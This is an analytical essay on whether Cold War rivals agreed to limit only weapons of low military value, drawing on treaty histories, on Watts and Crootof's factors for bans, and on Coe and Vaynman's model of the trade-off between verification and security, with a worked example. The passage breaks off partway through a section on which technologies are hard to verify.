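# Low Military Value as a Precondition for Cold War Cooperation on Dangerous Technologies

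## The claim and the Cold War agreements it draws on

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and between the alliances they led, from the late 1940s to 1991. Most of the Western allies belonged to NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, and most of the Eastern ones to the Warsaw Pact. The two blocs spent four decades preparing for war with each other and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. During the same period they signed many agreements to limit weapons. Some banned a whole class of arms, such as biological weapons. Others kept arms out of places where neither side had yet put them, such as the seabed.

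The low-value argument is a common explanation of why the Cold War blocs agreed to limit some weapons and not others. It holds that rivals limit a weapon only when they think it has little military use. The standard example is biological weapons, which the blocs agreed to ban in 1972, usually contrasted with the nuclear weapons they kept. If the argument is right, the prospects for controlling a new technology depend largely on how much armed forces want it. This is one reason Cold War treaties now come up so often in writing on artificial intelligence. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), for instance, compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and rates AI the less favourable case on most of them.

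### A strong form and a weak form

In the strong version of the argument, low military value is a necessary condition for agreement, so rivals never agree to limit a weapon they consider important, whatever inspections are on offer and however good their relations are. The weak version is that agreement is more likely the less a weapon is worth to its owners, but other factors also matter and can sometimes outweigh value.

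Careful writers tend to defend the weak form of the claim. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts at arms control since antiquity and concludes that states weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and danger to stability. It ranks military value first among the factors that affect whether states want arms control. In a shorter article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre write that arms control "is most often successful for weapons that are not especially valuable". But they reject the strong form. Scharre and Lamberth point out that poison gas has some military value even when it kills nobody, because the threat of it forces enemy troops to fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing. Most states have still refrained from using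 it, out of revulsion and fear of retaliation in kind.

The strong and weak forms of the claim need different evidence. A single clear case of rivals limiting a weapon that both thought important is enough to refute the strong form, so it makes sense to look for one in a list of treaties. The weak form describes a tendency, and establishing it requires comparing weapons that rivals agreed to limit with weapons that they did not. A list of treaties leaves out the second group, which includes valuable weapons on which talks failed and useless ones that nobody tried to negotiate over.

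The strong form is easy to confuse with the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible, a position that Sibylle Bauer associates with "hard realists". Gray's paradox is about whether an agreement is needed, whereas the low-value argument is about how much the weapon is worth. For example, two bitter enemies might easily agree to give up a weapon that neither wants, and Gray could reply that they did not need a treaty to do it.

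### Arms control and verification

Arms control, as used here, means an agreement between states to limit the development, production, deployment or use of weapons. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a treaty catalogue from the US Congressional Research Service, quotes a wider definition that covers all "military cooperation between potential enemies" aimed at making war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. That definition includes a telephone line between two capitals. Disarmament is narrower, since it means eliminating a military capability altogether. Arms control does not always reduce weapons, and *Arms Control and Disarmament* notes that some agreements allow one or more parties to increase theirs.

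Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. A state can do some of this with its own satellites and other intelligence systems, which diplomats call national technical means. For the rest it needs the other side's cooperation, mainly in allowing on-site inspections. Satellites can count missile silos, which are large and fixed, but they cannot show what a laboratory is growing. Inspectors can look inside the laboratory, though they may also learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor by itself.

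### The main agreements, 1959–1993

The dates and limits in the table mostly follow an earlier edition of the catalogue, the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022). Most verification entries come from that edition and from Scharre and Lamberth. "Strategic" weapons are long-range nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | What it restricted | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | All military activity in Antarctica except support for science | On-site inspection of any station |
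| Hot Line Agreement, 1963 | No weapons; set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow | Nothing to verify |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Each side's own detection systems |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies | States' own means; visits to installations on the moon |
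| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by states without them | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed | States' own observation; complaint to the UN Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | No inspections; complaint to the UN Security Council |
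| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | No weapons; rules of conduct for ships and aircraft | No formal system |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Number of launchers for intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles | National technical means |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: two sites each, one from 1974 | National technical means |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | National technical means; further measures under a 1990 protocol |
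| Environmental Modification Convention, 1977 (in force 1978) | Hostile use of techniques that alter the environment | Complaint to the UN Security Council |
| SALT II, 1979 (never in force) | Strategic launchers and bombers: 2,400 each, falling to 2,250 | National technical means |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Unannounced military activities in Europe | Ground and aerial inspection |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection, data exchange, national technical means |
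| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, 1990 | Tanks, artillery and other major arms from the Atlantic to the Urals | On-site inspection, data exchange, national technical means |
| START, 1991 | Strategic forces: 6,000 attributed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspection |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Declarations, routine inspections, short-notice "challenge" inspections |

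### Signing, keeping and being changed

An agreement can count as a success because rivals sign it, because they keep it, or because it makes them do something they would not have done anyway. How well the low-value argument holds up depends on which test is used, and people who disagree about it are sometimes just using different tests.

Signature is the easiest test to apply, and it fits the usual wording of the argument, which is about what rivals will agree to. It also produces the most apparent counterexamples to the strong form. The table contains several treaties on nuclear forces, including the INF Treaty, which abolished missiles that both sides regarded as modern and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even with this test, it can be unclear whether an agreement should count. The two governments completed SALT II in June 1979, but President Carter withdrew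 it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, and it never came into force.

The BWC is the favourite example for this argument, but it is an awkward one if the test is compliance. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, yet *Introduction and Rationale*, a Brookings Institution chapter, records that Russia acknowledged a clandestine biological weapons programme after the Cold War. Soviet leaders may have valued these weapons more than this argument requires, or low military value may help to get a signature but do little to secure compliance. Either way, the treaty supports the argument less than its existence alone suggests. How much less depends on how strictly success is judged. Scharre and Lamberth use a lenient standard. They count an agreement as successful when it restrains what states do, treat success as a matter of degree, and place the biological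 and chemical bans among the most successful despite the violations.

Many of the agreements in the table look less significant under the hardest test, which is whether they changed anything. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cold War treaties seldom required either superpower to change its nuclear plans much. SALT I stopped construction of new intercontinental missile launchers when the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union 1,618, and it required neither to give up any of them. Some American critics of SALT II complained that its ceilings matched what the two sides had already deployed. *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, an article published before START was signed, predicted that the treaty would leave each side with a strategic arsenal of roughly the size it had in 1982, when the talks began.

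If a treaty on nuclear missiles left both sides' nuclear plans alone, a defender of the strong form can argue that neither side gave up anything it valued, so the treaty is no counterexample. That seems right, but a ban on weapons that nobody was about to build may have changed just as little. The Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* dismisses the treaties on Antarctica, nuclear tests, space and the seabed as of minor relevance to the most pressing problems of nuclear deployment. *Introduction and Rationale* gives more credit to the first three, because they closed off competition that each superpower might have found hard to resist if the other had gone ahead. The disagreement is about what would have happened without the treaties, which no one can observe directly. The nearest available evidence is the forces that each side had planned before the talks.

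### Judging military value without looking at the outcome

Testing the low-value argument requires evidence of a weapon's worth other than the agreement that restricts it. If a treaty is itself proof that the signatories did not want the weapon very much, then every agreement supports the argument, which becomes true by definition.

Military value here means what a weapon adds to a state's power in war or bargaining beyond what its other weapons provide. A weapon is central if its owner's war plans, deterrence or bargaining power depend on it, and marginal if losing it would change those war plans little. The historical sections below use five indicators to help distinguish the two: money and staff, numbers deployed, place in war plans, resistance by the armed forces, and the availability of substitutes.

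Money and staff indicate how useful a government thought a weapon was, because governments seldom spend heavily for years on something they think useless. But a biological weapons programme needs far less money than a fleet of missiles, so a small budget does not prove indifference. Better evidence is whether spending was rising or falling before the talks, and how it compared with spending on other weapons meant for the same task.

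The number of weapons deployed shows how far the armed forces had come to rely on them. Sean Watts, a legal scholar whose six criteria Scharre and Lamberth summarise, found that weapons already built into military operations tend to be hard to regulate. A count of zero is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that nobody wanted the weapon or that nobody had finished developing it. States may hesitate to give up a new technology because they do not yet know its value.

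War plans are the most direct evidence of whether a weapon meets the definition of central, because they show which targets it was to hit, which units trained with it and what commanders expected to do if they lost it. But they are among the papers that governments keep secret longest, and historians often have to study the Soviet side from memoirs and fragments of documents.

Resistance by the armed forces is evidence of a weapon's military value because officers usually know how useful it is to them. Scharre and Lamberth mention advocates within the military as one reason why a weapon already in service is harder to ban than one that hasn't been built. But officers may also object for reasons unrelated to military value. In the 1980s the Soviet military opposed on-site inspections, and according to Coe and Vaynman, the political leadership concluded that this had more to do with hiding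 waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. Objections to losing a weapon should therefore be considered separately from objections to admitting inspectors.

An effective weapon can still have low military value if its owner has another way to do the same job. Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar on whom Scharre and Lamberth draw, found that weapons are difficult to ban when they are the only means to some end. Conversely, just after the Cold War, states accepted a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently but kept "dazzlers", which blind an enemy for a short time and serve much the same purpose in battle.

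All five indicators must describe what each government believed before it signed. The United States built the one missile-defence site the ABM Treaty still allowed it after 1974, ran it briefly, and closed it because it was not worth the cost. The closure is evidence of what Americans learned afterwards, but it does not show whether they or the Soviet leaders considered missile defence marginal in 1972. The two sides may also have valued the same weapon differently, and the strong form of the claim requires both to have thought it had little military value.

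The indicators help only partly when a class of weapons is central but some of its members are marginal. A state with a thousand missiles, for example, may not much miss the last hundred. If the strong form allows for this, almost any treaty that trims a large arsenal is consistent with it, and it becomes very hard to refute. Its defenders can fairly cite such a treaty as support only if evidence from before the agreement shows that the weapons given up mattered little. Treaties that abolished a whole class, or that stopped a build-up its owner had already planned and paid for, are a harder test of the argument.

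## The case that rivals limit only weapons they can do without

The low-value argument is older than the Cold War. In a 1928 study of aerial bombardment, M. W. Royse noted that delegates to the Hague peace conference had condemned expanding bullets and bombs dropped from balloons, but not high-explosive shells, mines or torpedoes. Royse concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Crootof (2015) quotes the passage in *The Killer Robots Are Here* and finds that recent practice supports it "to some degree".

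A defender of this argument has to explain why rivals usually refuse to give up valuable weapons. A ban applies to both sides, so two rivals with equal stocks could give up even an excellent weapon, keep the same relative position and save money. Part of the explanation is that rivals seldom value a weapon equally, and the one that gains more from it has a reason to refuse. If no other weapon can do the same job, a side that gives it up also has nothing to fall back on when the other cheats. Cheating also brings a greater advantage when the weapon is valuable, especially in wartime, when a government that fears defeat will not care much about a treaty it signed.

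The best evidence for this comes from weapons that became more useful after states had agreed to limit them. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. By the time they renewed it in 1907, the aeroplane had been invented, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia, all parties to the first declaration, did not ratify the second (Watts 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*). Something similar may be happening to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that just after the Cold War many governments felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. Several eastern European countries have recently taken or considered steps to leave the treaty, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*. In both cases the weapon became more valuable and support for the ban fell, which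 is what we would expect if rivals limit only weapons they can do without.

### What makes a weapon hard to ban

Watts reviewed the legal history of more than a dozen kinds of weapon, from poison to nuclear bombs, and named six traits that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate. The first is effectiveness, which he divides into access and dominance. Access means reaching an enemy that other weapons can't. Flamethrowers and other incendiaries can kill soldiers inside fortifications, and despite long campaigns against them, the law restricts their use only near civilians. Dominance means the power to decide a battle or a war, and nuclear weapons are his main example. He admits that their ability to win a war between two nuclear powers is debatable, but their owners still want them as deterrents.

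His second trait, novelty, has mixed effects. States accepted early limits on gas and bombing from the air but resisted them on submarines and nuclear weapons. Wide deployment makes regulation harder but doesn't prevent it, since land mines and cluster munitions were both in wide use before many states banned them. A weapon is medically compatible if field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes. Weapons that cause ordinary wounds tend to escape regulation, whereas states readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Disruptiveness is the power to upset a social or military order, as the crossbow did when it let a commoner kill a knight. Those at the top of the old order try to ban such weapons and almost always fail. The last trait is notoriety, or public disapproval, which a patient campaign can raise enough to overcome effectiveness and wide deployment, as happened with land mines.

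Crootof looked only at bans, and counted one as successful if states enacted it and it limited the weapon's use. She found eight factors that help. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless injury, strikes indiscriminately, is ineffective, or can be replaced by another weapon. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, if earlier law covers similar weapons, if the public cares, and if enough states commit themselves, including those that make or use the weapon. Cruelty and indiscriminate effects matter less than one might expect, because campaigners allege them against nearly every weapon and states can disagree in good faith. Nuclear-armed states, for example, keep their weapons even though almost everyone regards them as indiscriminate.

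Scharre and Lamberth report that both Watts and Crootof consider effectiveness arguably the most important factor. This is roughly right for Watts, who writes that it "may be" the most important because weapons exist to impose one side's will on another. But he also concedes that political, cultural or religious factors may outweigh anything about the weapon itself. The description fits Crootof less well, since she puts ineffectiveness third, says that her list gives no weights, and calls state commitment the best indicator of success. However, commitment is so close to success that it explains little, and she treats it as partly a result of the other factors. The low-value argument gets more support from her finding that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, the only means of achieving some end. Later that year, Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on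 Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) merged the two lists and put ineffectiveness first, followed by the existence of substitutes, but did not call the order a ranking.

### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth group these traits into two factors, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is whether states want a limit, which depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness. Feasibility is whether the limit can work once they want it. Arms control has the best chance when both are high.

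Feasibility depends on four things. First, the rule must be clear. Any soldier can understand "no gas", whereas rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances tend to break down in war. Second, states must be able to comply. Maritime law required submarines to warn merchant ships and ensure the crew's safety before sinking them, but a surfaced submarine was easy to ram or shell and had no room for prisoners. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, and the restraint that Britain and Germany had shown over bombing cities soon collapsed. Third, states need a way to see whether others comply, with or without inspectors. Finally, an agreement is easier to reach when it needs few parties, and the Cold War superpowers could often reach one between themselves.

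The main illustration of desirability is the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs, even though nuclear weapons kill more civilians, cause more suffering and do lasting damage to the environment. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to military value. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than one per cent of the war's dead, although the armies fired 66 million gas shells. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but almost never used it in battle, because each expected retaliation in kind and little gain. British planners thought explosive bombs would work better than gas against German troops landing on the beaches, and meant to save the gas for ports the enemy had already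 taken.

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, do something no other weapon does. In 2022 Lamberth and Scharre described this as a decisive battlefield advantage. A year later they called nuclear weapons "uniquely politically effective". The later description fits the Cold War better, since neither superpower used a nuclear weapon against the other.

The comparison is good evidence that horribleness alone does not produce a ban. It is weaker evidence that low military value does, because the two weapons differ in other ways. Gas, for instance, inherited a taboo on poison more than two thousand years old, and nuclear weapons did not. The nuclear powers also accepted some limits. Crootof remarks that states may be willing to regulate what they will not prohibit, and gives nuclear weapons as the example. A defender could rescue the strong form of the claim by confining it to outright bans, but it would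 then be much narrower than a claim about what rivals can agree to limit. Scharre and Lamberth don't accept even the narrower claim, and call it "oversimplified" to conclude that states can never ban a useful weapon.

### Counting successes and failures

Scharre and Lamberth's summary table of attempts at arms control comes from Scharre's 2020 doctoral thesis. Its 44 rows run from the prohibition of poisoned arrows in the Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu text, to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Each row gives the rule's date, type, legal status and motive, and an assessment of its success. A few rows record restraint without a formal agreement, such as the superpowers' decision not to engage in an anti-satellite arms race.

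The table has no column for military value, so testing the low-value argument against it requires adding one. The figures below rest on a judgement of how much states were giving up in each row, given the weapon's usefulness as described in the accompanying case studies. They leave out three ancient rules whose success is unknown and five rows with in-between verdicts such as "mixed success".

| Value of what states gave up | Successful | Failed or short-lived |
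|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 0 |
| Mixed | 14 | 3 |
| High | 2 | 6 |

The low-value group includes poison, biological weapons, bases in Antarctica and on the moon, and guns in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who fought hardly any battles in some 250 years of rule. The mixed group includes blinding lasers, chemical weapons, land mines, missile defences and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members gave up the option of building nuclear weapons rather than weapons they already had. The six high-value failures are the medieval ban on crossbows, Henry VIII's restrictions on guns, two attempts to control submarines, the ban on bombing undefended cities, and the naval treaties between the world wars.

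These figures fit the weak form of the argument well, since every attempt to limit something of low value succeeded, compared with two of the eight attempts on things of high value. They fit the strong form poorly, because it allows no high-value successes. The two successes, the INF Treaty and the series of limits on strategic nuclear forces that started with SALT I, both began as American–Soviet agreements during the Cold War. One of the failures also fits the strong form poorly, because the naval treaties restrained the battleships and aircraft carriers of the leading sea powers for 14 years before Japan let them lapse.

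The results depend on how military value is judged. The ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed is rated low here because neither side gave up much by accepting it, though nuclear weapons were central to both. Rating each row by the value of the weapon, rather than by what states gave up, would raise the number of high-value successes from two to eight. Someone who thinks Soviet leaders badly wanted biological weapons would move the BWC out of the low group. The rows also differ in size, since five agreements on strategic weapons share one row, while several treaties on nuclear-free zones appear in two. The Japanese case was one government's domestic policy, with no rival to bargain with.

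Attempts to limit the same weapon have sometimes failed and later succeeded. The 1899 ban on gas shells failed, but later bans on chemical weapons mostly held. The 1980 rules on land mines also failed, and the 1997 ban has done better. A fall in perceived value may explain the change for gas, because the First World War had shown that gas did not win wars. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the change for mines to the rules themselves, since the 1980 agreement tried to keep mines away from civilians while the 1997 treaty simply prohibited them. By the same reasoning, they suggest that a complete ban on bombers or submarines might have worked where rules on their use did not. That looks optimistic for submarines, because France and others refused such a ban when Britain proposed it at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22.

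### Missing cases, circular evidence and early bans

A catalogue of attempts, like a list of treaties, omits every weapon that nobody tried to limit. This isn't a problem for Scharre and Lamberth, who ask only why some attempts succeed and others fail, but it matters for the low-value argument. Governments seldom propose giving up weapons they value, so adding the missing valuable weapons would probably strengthen the tendency for limits to fall on weapons of low value. Adding the missing low-value ones, however, would weaken any claim that low value is enough to bring about agreement.

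Listing technologies first and then looking for agreements would test the low-value argument more fairly than any catalogue of bans. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) started with a list of technologies and a written code book, but they coded for dual use, meaning whether each technology had both civilian and military applications. Testing the low-value argument would require a similar list coded for military value.

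Even with better-selected cases, writers would still tend to judge a weapon's value after it had been banned. Royse called expanding bullets inefficient in 1928, nearly thirty years after states had banned them in war. Police forces and hunters prefer them today because, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, they are better than ordinary bullets at stopping whatever they hit. Chemical weapons are even harder to classify. Watts says states agreed to ban them because they offered too little advantage, whereas Crootof says they have proved useful in many situations and states banned them anyway. Whether the ban supports the low-value argument or counts against it depends on which account is right, and the ban itself cannot settle that. British planners' preference for explosives on the beaches is better evidence, because they were comparing two ways of stopping an invasion.

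An agreement can also be the reason a weapon has little value. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in combat. According to Watts, the US Army reportedly had at least ten laser systems in development at the time, though they seem to have been meant mainly to defeat optical equipment. Scharre and Lamberth think blinding lasers and environmental weapons would undoubtedly have had some military value. No armed force has fielded either, so nobody's war plans depend on them, and they look marginal partly because states agreed to leave them alone. A ban can also change attitudes. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as unlawful because they are indiscriminate, without citing the treaty that prohibits them.

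Campaigners sometimes try to get a weapon banned before armed forces rely on it. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* describes opponents of such weapons as wanting a ban before anyone has shown that the weapons are militarily useful. Acting early may help campaigners, but Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, sees uncertainty about effectiveness as a reason for states to resist regulation.

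States banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone knew how useful they would be, and the ban failed in the First World War. By the spring of 1915, Germany was desperate to break the stalemate on the Western Front and feared that France might use gas first. It released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the ban's wording did not cover, and before long both sides were firing gas from artillery in open breach of the ban. Gas made little difference to the outcome of the war, but Germany's hope that it would was enough to undermine the ban.

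## The case that verification, not value, decides

Two rivals may both want to limit a valuable weapon and still fail to agree, because neither can check on the other without learning too much. On this view, the outcome depends more on how safely each side can verify the other's compliance than on the weapon's value. Coe and Vaynman's formal version of the argument starts from the apparent waste in military spending, which was about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016. States arm partly to bargain from strength, so two rivals could in principle work out what settlement an arms race would lead to, agree to it at once and save the money. Even a government that believes in nuclear superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible, so the belief alone doesn't explain why it would refuse a deal.

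Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse to let rivals verify their compliance because access that reveals enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. For example, inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman therefore find fear of secret cheating incomplete as the usual explanation for why rivals fail to agree on arms control, since a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

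### How the model works

The model has two states, A and B, which disagree over a set of issues. Only B can arm, though Coe and Vaynman get similar results in an appendix where both can. In each of many short periods, A either acts against B (by attacking it, imposing sanctions or building arms of its own) or offers a division of the disputed issues. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. The investment may take several periods to succeed. Once it does, both sides know, and B can demand a better settlement. Until then, A may fail to detect the investment, but is more likely to detect it if B allows monitoring.

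Without a deal, B arms itself and stays closed, while A either puts up with this or fights. B stays closed because openness would help A in a war or an arms race, not because it wants to hide the arming, which A expects anyway.

Under a deal, A gives B better terms only as long as A sees no sign that B is arming. In a closed deal, A relies on its own intelligence, such as spies, intercepted messages and satellite pictures. In an open deal, B helps A monitor it by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting on its own forces.

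A closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat:

- k is what one period of investment in arms costs B.
- λ is the probability that the investment succeeds in that period.
- W is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the new arms.
- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses, so W − V is the gain from arming.
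- δ is a number below 1 that discounts the gain, because it arrives one period later.

The left-hand side is B's expected penalty. S, the surplus, is what the two sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict, and it is the most A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if its investment succeeds, since A then knows about it. B also loses it if the investment fails and A detects the attempt, which A does with probability τ. The deal holds when the expected penalty is at least as large as the temptation.

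### A worked example

For illustration, let δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2 and S = 2. The left-hand side is then 0.19 + 1.71τ. If the gain from arming is 5, the right-hand side is 0.275, and A must detect cheating with a probability of about 0.05 per period. If the gain is 15, the right-hand side is 1.225 and the probability must be about 0.61.

| Gain from arming (W − V) | Detection needed per period |
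|---|---|
| 2 | None, because cheating costs more than it is likely to bring |
| 4 | None, because B would lose the reward if its arming succeeded |
| 5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.61 |
| 20 (upper limit) | 0.88 |

The upper limit is 20 because, with this δ, everything in dispute is worth 20 in total over all future periods. A more valuable weapon therefore needs closer monitoring, and one of low enough value needs none.

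But value can also favour a deal. Valuable weapons are often expensive, so the two sides save more by avoiding an arms race. If S were 4 instead of 2, a gain of 15 would require detection of only about 0.25. The terms of the agreement also matter. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power much more if there were no others.

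### When inspectors learn too much

If A's own intelligence is insufficient, B has to allow monitoring, and the deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring, enough to deter B from cheating. The security requirement sets a maximum, beyond which monitoring would reveal so much that A would rather use the information to attack or out-arm B than keep the deal. Suppose A needs to detect cheating with a probability of 0.61. A deal is possible if inspections can raise detection to 0.8 before they reach the security limit, but not if they reach it at 0.5, even though both sides would have been better off with a deal.

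The trade-off is harsher for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work could go on at many military bases and pass for tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would need access to all those bases.

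Whether a state accepts inspection also depends on what else the inspectors might find. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors until the American-led invasion of 2003. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

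### Could inspection make any weapon negotiable?

Coe and Vaynman's Corollary 2 covers the case where monitoring reveals only whether B is arming. The trade-off then disappears, and the two sides can always reach a deal, however much B would gain from the weapon. B can grant enough access to make cheating pointless without harming itself, and both sides save the expense of an arms race. If this is right, a weapon's value can never prevent agreement by itself, and the strong form of the low-value argument is wrong.

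The result depends on demanding assumptions. The proof in Coe and Vaynman's appendix takes k and λ to be arbitrarily small, so that B makes almost no progress before A can react. In the worked example with a gain of 15, the deal fails once λ rises above about 0.15, even if A detects every attempt, because detection comes a period late and the investment may have succeeded by then. Without a deal, A could have struck first, so accepting one gives B a head start. In the main article, Coe and Vaynman extend the result to a state that could "swiftly acquire a decisive new military capability". This seems to go further than the proof allows, because the value of a weapon that is both decisive and quick to build can block even a perfectly monitored deal.

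The model also assumes that B will reveal its new weapons as soon as it has them, to bargain with them. This is reasonable for a nuclear bomb but less so for a weapon that a government means to keep secret until a war. Another assumption is that both sides know everything about each other, including how much B would gain from the weapons, except whether B is currently investing in them. Real governments often have to guess how much a rival wants a weapon.

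For nuclear weapons, the model's most important assumption is that the two sides have a surplus to share. In the model, arms are a costly way of getting a better settlement, and both sides could do better without the expense. A government that believes its weapons prevent war would not see giving them up as a saving, however good the inspections were. The model also has B start without the new weapon, so it covers a decision not to acquire one. By the time the superpowers began serious talks, each already had a large arsenal that its war plans depended on.

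### Battleships, aircraft and armies between the world wars

The 1920s and 1930s are a good test because the same powers discussed several kinds of weapon at the same time. They limited battleships and other large warships in the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930, but they also discussed air and land forces and reached no agreement.

Battleships were important weapons. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the dreadnought, a battleship with many large guns, was the dominant warship until aircraft carriers replaced it in the Second World War. But a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long "from one source or another". The treaties did not provide for inspections. Spies could miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, but the Admiralty thought they would notice any large one.

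Aircraft and armies were much harder to watch. Factories that made civil aircraft could quickly switch to military ones, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have kept track of both. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials believed the Allies' supervision of German disarmament after the First World War had worked. France therefore insisted on inspections in any wider agreement on air or land forces.

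Britain refused to allow inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers worried about France in particular, because Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to protect it from German attack. If French inspectors saw the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, France might stop believing the promise. The United States similarly worried about letting the Japanese see its defences in the Philippines.

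The naval treaties fit the strong form of the low-value argument poorly, but they fit the verification argument well because each power could monitor the others' battleships by itself. A defender of the strong form could reply that the treaties capped battleships without abolishing them, and that the navies moved their competition elsewhere. Vaynman and Volpe note that the Washington treaty set off a race in heavy cruisers built up to its limits. Still, the powers limited the ships that mattered most to them.

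Verification less clearly explains the failure to limit aircraft. Coe and Vaynman say that governments couldn't tell military aviation from civil aviation, whereas Vaynman and Volpe's appendix rates aircraft as highly distinguishable from 1903 onwards. Jane Vaynman co-wrote both works. The two claims are partly compatible, because a fighter may look nothing like an airliner even if the same factory can make both. But Vaynman and Volpe count the speed of conversion as part of distinguishability, and their case study of aircraft doesn't discuss the failed interwar talks.

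Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for another explanation, that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Each state tended to describe the arms it relied on as defensive. Coe and Vaynman did not examine the number of parties, which may also have mattered, since the naval treaties needed only a few sea powers to agree.

Easy monitoring could not save the naval treaties once politics in Germany and Japan had changed.

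### Real and convenient objections to inspection

Coe and Vaynman find signs of the same trade-off in almost every Cold War negotiation. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but put more American secrets at risk, and it recommended restricting inspections to protect those secrets. The Soviet Union made a similar point at the United Nations in 1959. According to Coe and Vaynman, later agreements became possible when satellites made inspections unnecessary, as in SALT I, or when negotiators found less revealing ways to inspect, as in the INF Treaty.

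Governments that complain about verification may have other reasons for refusing a deal. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and that Washington could claim the "moral high ground". When the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers in 1964, Moscow rejected the inspections but also objected that a freeze would leave it behind. A government that wants to keep its weapons has an incentive to blame the inspection terms. The private British papers of the 1930s are therefore better evidence for the trade-off than diplomats' public statements.

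The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share shows that the settings are important, but it does not measure how much spending the trade-off caused.

### Which technologies are hard to verify

Vaynman and Volpe extend the argument from a few negotiations to military technology in general. They note that nearly every military technology is dual use, so the label alone can't explain why states limit some and not others. They use two properties to explain the difference instead.

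Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert the civilian version to military use. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely.

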